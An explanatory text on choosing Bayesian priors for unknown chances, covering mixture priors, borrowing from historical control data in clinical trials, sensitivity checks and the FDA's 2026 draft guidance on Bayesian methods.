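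A bettor who buys whenever buying is worthwhile under at least one prior in the set does better. They stop only when tails lead by two. If the chance of heads is 0.6, they eventually stop with probability 4/9, compared with 2/3 for a short-sighted bettor with a flat prior. The same set can therefore lead to more exploration than the flat prior or to none, depending on the decision rule.

Average profit at random prices, however, leaves out one of the main reasons for abstaining, which is protection against dealers who know more. *Shady Gambles* (2008), a blog post that sides with White against imprecise credences, considers the worry that such dealers can easily exploit people who must always take a side. If a dealer knows that the chance of heads is 0.1 and offers a ticket on heads for 0.45, a flat-prior bettor who ignores the dealer's motives buys it and loses 0.35 on average. A Maximin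 bettor with Walley's set declines.

But a single prior can provide the same protection if the bettor treats the offer as evidence. A bettor who thinks that dealers mostly sell overpriced tickets should lower their credence in heads when a dealer offers to sell them a ticket on heads, and may then decline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar proposal by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, that people make Ellsberg's choices because they suspect that whoever offers a bet has an advantage.

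## When should a prior depart from flat, and how can the risk be limited?

A bettor who distrusts a dealer's offer is using knowledge that didn't come from the tosses. Most people who face an unknown chance have some knowledge like this, even if only that coins rarely favor one side by much. They have to decide when it is good enough to replace the flat prior, and how to limit the risk if it is wrong.

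### Who has to justify a prior?

Objective Bayesians hold that a person's evidence determines which prior they should have. Someone with no evidence that the chance is high or low must start from a fixed default, which for Laplace was the flat prior and for others is the Jeffreys prior. Anyone who uses a different prior must justify it. The main argument is that two people with the same evidence shouldn't reach different conclusions. If people could choose their priors freely, they could draw almost any conclusion from a small sample.

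Subjective Bayesians, such as de Finetti, Leonard Savage and Dennis Lindley, require only that a person's credences obey the rules of probability. They permit the flat prior, since someone might hold those opinions, but deny that anyone must adopt it. They add that total ignorance is rare, and that the flat prior is itself an opinion that needs as much justification as any other.

In 1963, Savage, Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman pointed out that a flat prior gives nearly the right answer once the data favor a narrow range of chances, provided the person's real opinion is roughly even across that range and not much denser elsewhere. This justifies the flat prior as an approximation after many tosses, but not as a guide to the first few bets.

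Tokdar, in *Choosing a Prior Distribution*, says experts must convince others that their beliefs are justified, but he denies that an analysis with a default prior is more objective than one without. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* adds that analysts who call their methods objective make their assumptions harder to find. Gelman, in *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations*, finds the labels "objective" and "subjective" unclear.

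Both sides want any available evidence to shape the prior, so they disagree more about principles than about bets. How much justification a prior needs also depends on who has to be persuaded. A researcher has to give strangers reasons they can check. Bettors don't have to persuade anyone, so they only lose money if they ignore what they know.

Suppose, for example, that an ordinary coin lands heads three times in a row. The flat prior then gives a credence of 0.8 in heads on the next toss, so its holder would pay 79 cents for a ticket on heads. Someone with a Beta(100,100) prior has a credence of 0.507. If the coin is fair, the flat prior's expected loss on the next ticket is 0.09, more than a third of the most anyone could expect to earn on it. Objective and subjective Bayesians would both tell this bettor to use what everyone knows about coins.

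### What counts as a good reason?

Physical symmetry is a good reason for a prior mean of 1/2, but the prior size has to come from experience. An unfamiliar object with two matching sides might justify the same mean as an ordinary coin but a much smaller prior size, because nobody has a record of tossing such objects.

Expert judgment can supply both numbers. Tokdar describes a method of repeated halving, which relies on the finding that people judge midpoints more reliably than spreads. His example is the share of girls among births with placenta previa, a complication of pregnancy. The statistician asks the expert for a value that the share is equally likely to be above or below. Suppose the expert says 0.485. The statistician then asks the expert to assume the share is above 0.485 and split that range in the same way, and the expert says 0.6. A computer search finds the Beta distribution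 with this median and upper quartile, Beta(4.34, 4.59).

A third answer can serve as a check. If the expert puts the lower quartile at 0.4, the fit is only rough, because the lower quartile of Beta(4.34,4.59) is 0.371. Eliciting the expert's prior made little difference here. In the data, 437 of 980 births were girls. The expert's prior, the flat prior, the Jeffreys prior and the Haldane prior all give a posterior median of 0.45 and a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.48.

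In *Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them*, Oke (2026) recommends basing informed priors on published research instead of a single expert's opinion. Oke also suggests translating a prior into equivalent data and questioning the source of those data as critically as the study itself. A Beta prior is easy to translate this way. An expert who proposes Beta(100,1) is claiming something like a hundred successes and one failure, and should be able to show where they came from.

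### From a record to a and b

Records of similar cases are usually the best reason to lean. Suppose that eight earlier trials each gave a placebo to 100 patients. The share who improved averaged 0.30, and its variance between trials was 0.0084, a standard deviation of about 0.09. Part of this variation is luck, since 100 patients measure a trial's true chance only roughly. If V is the observed variance, m the average share and n the number of patients in each trial, the variance of the true chances is about

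v = [V − m(1−m)/n] / (1 − 1/n)

which here is 0.0064. A Beta distribution has variance m(1−m)/(s+1), so the prior size that matches v is

s = m(1−m)/v − 1

This gives a size of 32. Multiplying it by 0.30 and 0.70 gives a = 9.6 and b = 22.4.

The eight trials had 800 patients, but the prior has the weight of only 32, because each old patient is evidence about the chance in their own trial and the next trial will have its own chance. Larger trials would measure the eight old chances more precisely, but they wouldn't bring the new one any closer to the average. The next table gives the typical error for a new trial whose chance varies from the average as much as the old ones did. The last column uses a prior that gives all 800 patients full weight.

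| New patients | Flat prior | Beta(9.6,22.4) | Beta(240,560) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.085 | 0.060 | 0.077 |
| 100 | 0.044 | 0.039 | 0.071 |

With 100 new patients, counting every old one in full is much worse than ignoring them all.

Eight trials also give only a rough estimate of the variance. By a normal approximation, they are compatible with a prior size from about 5 to about 130. A value towards the low end is safer, because the loss from a wrong mean grows in proportion to the size, while the gain from a right one grows much more slowly.

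Statisticians who plan clinical trials reason in the same way. *Summarizing historical information on controls in clinical trials* treats the variation between trials as the key quantity, and *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) describes priors that become less informative as this variation grows. Schmidli and Weber (2018) give the example of a trial of secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. A traditional design would have given the drug to 24 patients and a placebo to 24, but the planners could draw on eight similar trials with more than 500 placebo patients in total. Their prior, Beta(11,32), counts for as much as 43 patients and allowed them to give a placebo to only six people.

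### Keeping some weight on the flat prior

A smaller prior size reduces the harm from a wrong mean, but it also gives up some of the benefit of a right one. A *mixture prior* is often a better hedge. Suppose someone puts weight w on the flat prior and the remaining 1−w on an informed one. The probability they give to any record D of tosses is then

P(D) = w × P_flat(D) + (1−w) × P_informed(D)

The second term can't be negative, so

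P(D) ≥ w × P_flat(D)

This holds for every possible record and assumes nothing about how the coin behaves. If w is 1/2, total log loss is never more than one bit above the flat prior's, and a Kelly bettor ends with at least half of what they would have had using the flat prior. Priors that put a lump of probability on an exceptionless law had the same protection. Dropping the first term instead of the second shows that the bettor also ends with at least 1−w times what they would have had using the informed prior.

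A person updates a mixture by updating each part in the usual way and then shifting weight towards the part that gave the data a higher probability. The table shows how belief changes for someone who starts with half their belief on Beta(100,1) and half on the flat prior.

| Tosses seen | Weight on Beta(100,1) | Credence in heads, flat prior alone | Mixture | Beta(100,1) alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
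| None | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.745 | 0.990 |
| One tail | 0.019 | 0.333 | 0.346 | 0.980 |
| Ten tails | about 2 in 10¹³ | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.901 |
| Nine heads, one tail | 0.478 | 0.833 | 0.904 | 0.982 |

A single tail makes this person nearly abandon Beta(100,1), because that prior gave a tail a probability of only 1/101. Later heads can restore its weight. A particular sequence of nine heads and one tail has probability 0.0083 under Beta(100,1) and 0.0091 under the flat prior, so the weight returns to near a half even if the tail came first.

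After ten heads, a Kelly bettor using this mixture would have turned $1 into $512, compared with $931 under Beta(100,1) alone. After ten tails, the bettor would have $47 with the mixture, half as much as with the flat prior, and almost nothing with Beta(100,1).

The guarantee also limits losses in the ticket market. With natural logarithms, the expected extra log loss on a toss is at least twice the squared error, so a bettor's total expected loss on tickets is at most half their total extra log loss. If the chance of heads is 0.1, the mixture's expected loss over a hundred bets is therefore at most about 1.4. Over the same bets, the expected loss is 0.67 with the flat prior and 40 with Beta(100,1).

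### Borrowing from past patients

*Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information* (Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues, 2014) brought this kind of hedge to priors built from earlier trials. One part of the mixture summarizes the earlier control groups, and the other is vague. If the new control patients respond very differently from the old ones, weight moves to the vague part, so the old data count for less.

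Pan (2026), in *Qualify-Then-Borrow*, used simulations to test how well this works when the past data are misleading. Each simulated trial had 50 patients on a new treatment and 25 controls, of whom 30% would respond on average. The prior for the controls put half its weight on up to 250 past patients and half on Beta(1,1). Pan set the standard for success so that a useless treatment would meet it about 2.3% of the time in a trial without past data.

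The mixture helped when past and present patients had the same response rate. With 250 past patients, leaving them out gave a mean squared error 1.7 times as large as using the mixture. The probability of detecting a treatment that raised the response rate to 50% grew from 46.6% with 25 past patients to 58.7% with 250, and false positives stayed below the target.

When only 15% of past patients had responded, the old data made the new controls look less responsive than they were, which made a useless treatment look effective. With 250 past patients, an analysis that pooled old and new controls had a false-positive rate of 62.7%, compared with 10.0% for the mixture. The mixture's rate was still more than four times that of a trial that ignored the old data.

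The weight on the old data had hardly moved, averaging 0.45 after the trial, because the flat prior spreads its probability over every possible count. Suppose 38 of the 250 past patients responded, and 7 of the 25 new controls do, which is close to the true 30%. The old data give that count a probability of 5.2%, while the flat part gives each of the 26 possible counts 3.8%, so the weight on the misleading history rises from 0.5 to 0.58. Data correct a prior that is half Beta(100,1) and half flat much faster, because Beta(100,1) makes such extreme predictions.

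Making the second part even vaguer makes this worse if the weights stay the same. Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* that as a symmetric Beta second part approaches Beta(0,0), the weight on the history approaches 1 after any record with both successes and failures, however badly the history fits. Such a second part puts nearly all its probability on response rates close to 0 or 1, so almost any other prior predicts a mixed record better.

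Their remedy is to choose the weight and the vague component together. By their formula, putting a weight of 0.8 on the history with the Jeffreys prior borrows about as much as a weight of 0.06 with Beta(0.01,0.01). In their example, the Jeffreys prior gives a worst false-positive rate about 6% higher, so they favor very vague components with a small weight on the history. This suits a trial with a hundred control patients, but the flat prior is a better fallback for someone who bets from the first toss. After one head, a bettor with 94% of their belief on Beta(0.01,0.01) would be almost certain of another.

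A mixture cannot establish whether past cases are relevant. Pan compares two sets of past patients with the same recorded response rate of 37%. In one set, the rate had drifted from the true 30%. In the other, the rate was 30%, but the records wrongly listed a tenth of the non-responders as responders. A method that uses only outcomes treats both sets alike. Pan therefore recommends checking how past researchers chose their patients and measured results before checking whether the numbers agree, and then repairing or excluding data with known faults.

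Analysts can adjust for some differences between past and new patients. In another of Pan's simulations, 80% of past patients had a trait that made a response more likely, compared with half of the new ones. Comparing past and new patients separately among those with and without the trait cut the bias from 1.9 to 0.8 percentage points.

### Fitting the prior to many similar cases

The calculation that turned eight trials into Beta(9.6,22.4) is a simple form of *empirical Bayes*, in which a statistician estimates the prior from a collection of similar cases, often including the cases under study. Bradley Efron and Carl Morris gave a well-known example in their 1977 paper *Stein's Paradox in Statistics*. They took the batting averages of 18 major-league baseball players after 45 at-bats each in 1970 and tried to predict how the players would do for the rest of the season.

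Their method pulled each average almost four fifths of the way towards the group's average of 0.265, and the total squared error fell from 0.077 for the raw averages to 0.022. A Beta prior with a mean of 0.265 and a size of about 167 would pull the averages equally far. A flat prior would have left them almost unchanged, because it counts for only two at-bats.

The method works less well for unusual cases. Roberto Clemente, one of the best hitters of his time, had a raw average of 0.400. The method predicted 0.294, and he went on to hit 0.346. Anyone who knew his record from earlier seasons had a good reason to give him a separate prior. The fitted prior is also uncertain when there are only a few cases, as the range of sizes for the eight trials showed. A statistician who treats it as known will be overconfident.

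Other methods use the data to set the mixture weight. *WOW* (2025), a paper on borrowing from outside a trial, describes two. One reduces borrowing when old and new results differ by more than a clinically meaningful amount. The other, an empirical Bayes version, reduces it when the new results would be too surprising under the old data. Such rules can react faster than a fixed weight. But someone who chooses the weight after seeing the data no longer has a single prior, so the guarantee for mixtures doesn't automatically apply.

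### Testing how much the prior matters

*Sensitivity analysis* means repeating a calculation with other reasonable priors. One systematic way is *power-scaling*, which raises the prior density to a power α and rescales it. For a Beta prior this gives

Beta(α(a−1)+1, α(b−1)+1)

Raising the prior's density to a power below 1 weakens the prior, and a power above 1 strengthens it. After seven heads in ten tosses, Beta(10,10) gives a credence of 0.567 that the next toss will land heads. A power of 1/2 raises this to 0.595, and a power of 2 lowers it to 0.542. If a bet on heads would be worth taking at all three figures, the choice among these strengths doesn't affect whether to take it.

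Small changes in the prior's power may not reveal a large problem. For Beta(100,1), the same three credences are 0.935, 0.964 and 0.981, all far from the observed frequency of 0.7. Noa Kallioinen and colleagues, who developed power-scaling as a diagnostic, therefore scale the data too. Counting every toss twice lowers the credence from 0.964 to 0.942. When strengthening the prior and strengthening the data move the credence in opposite directions, the prior and data probably conflict.

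Another check is George Box's predictive p-value, the probability, under the prior, of a result no more probable than the one observed. The software package *bayprior* (2026) includes it among several checks. For seven heads in ten tosses, the p-value is about one in 1,800 under Beta(100,1), so the holder of that prior should reconsider it.

Neither check can detect a problem with the flat prior. Power-scaling leaves a flat prior unchanged, because any power of a constant is still a constant. A flat prior also makes every count of heads equally probable, so the p-value is always 1. It can still be a poor choice for an ordinary coin or a rare side effect, but only a comparison with a prior based on real knowledge can show this.

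### What the FDA recommends

In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance titled *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. It doesn't require a flat prior, and says that no single way of expressing a lack of information is universally preferred. It also warns that priors meant to express this lack can put weight on values known to be unlikely, and can imply unintended opinions when someone describes the unknown quantity in another way.

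*Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) lists Beta(1,1), Beta(0.5,0.5) and Beta(0.001,0.001) as possible non-informative priors, but they lead to very different credences after a single response.

The FDA says that companies that want to use an informed prior should fix it in advance, justify every source they use or leave out, and include evidence that counts against the drug. They should also report how many patients' worth of data the prior represents, simulate what happens when it conflicts with the trial data, and repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors, often including a non-informative one. A formal survey of experts may help to decide how much to borrow from earlier evidence, but the FDA asks companies to consult the agency before using one.

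Discounting is central to the advice. If researchers counted adult results in full when testing a drug on children, the adult data alone would often meet the usual standard for success, whatever happened to the children. The FDA describes fixed discounts, which count each past patient as a fraction of a new one. In the example of the eight placebo groups, a fixed discount of 0.04 would count 800 patients as 32. The FDA also describes mixtures and other methods that borrow less when the old and new results disagree. It interprets the weight on each part of a mixture as the probability that its source applies, and says that choosing the weight is the main difficulty.

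The FDA also recommends against using the false-positive rate to measure a prior's influence. That rate assumes that the treatment has no effect, whereas a company that borrows favorable results has evidence of one. By this reasoning, Pan's figure of 10.0% applies if the earlier results are misleading, and its importance depends on how likely that is. The FDA still wants simulations to include the case of no effect.

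These recommendations are neither binding nor final. The FDA took comments until March 13, 2026, and its list *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which runs to October 20, 2026, still includes only the draft. The FDA's earlier Bayesian guidance for medical devices took from 2006 to 2010 to become final, according to *Bayesian Models and Methods in Public Policy and Government Settings* (2011).

Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, calls the draft a landmark and stresses that companies must justify their priors and test their designs in advance. But RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that the biostatistician Scott Evans and his co-authors fear wider use of Bayesian methods could make trial results less reliable and harder to replicate. The FDA has already accepted an informed prior. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, a treatment that prevents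 a recurring gut infection, after a trial whose main analysis formally included results from an earlier trial.
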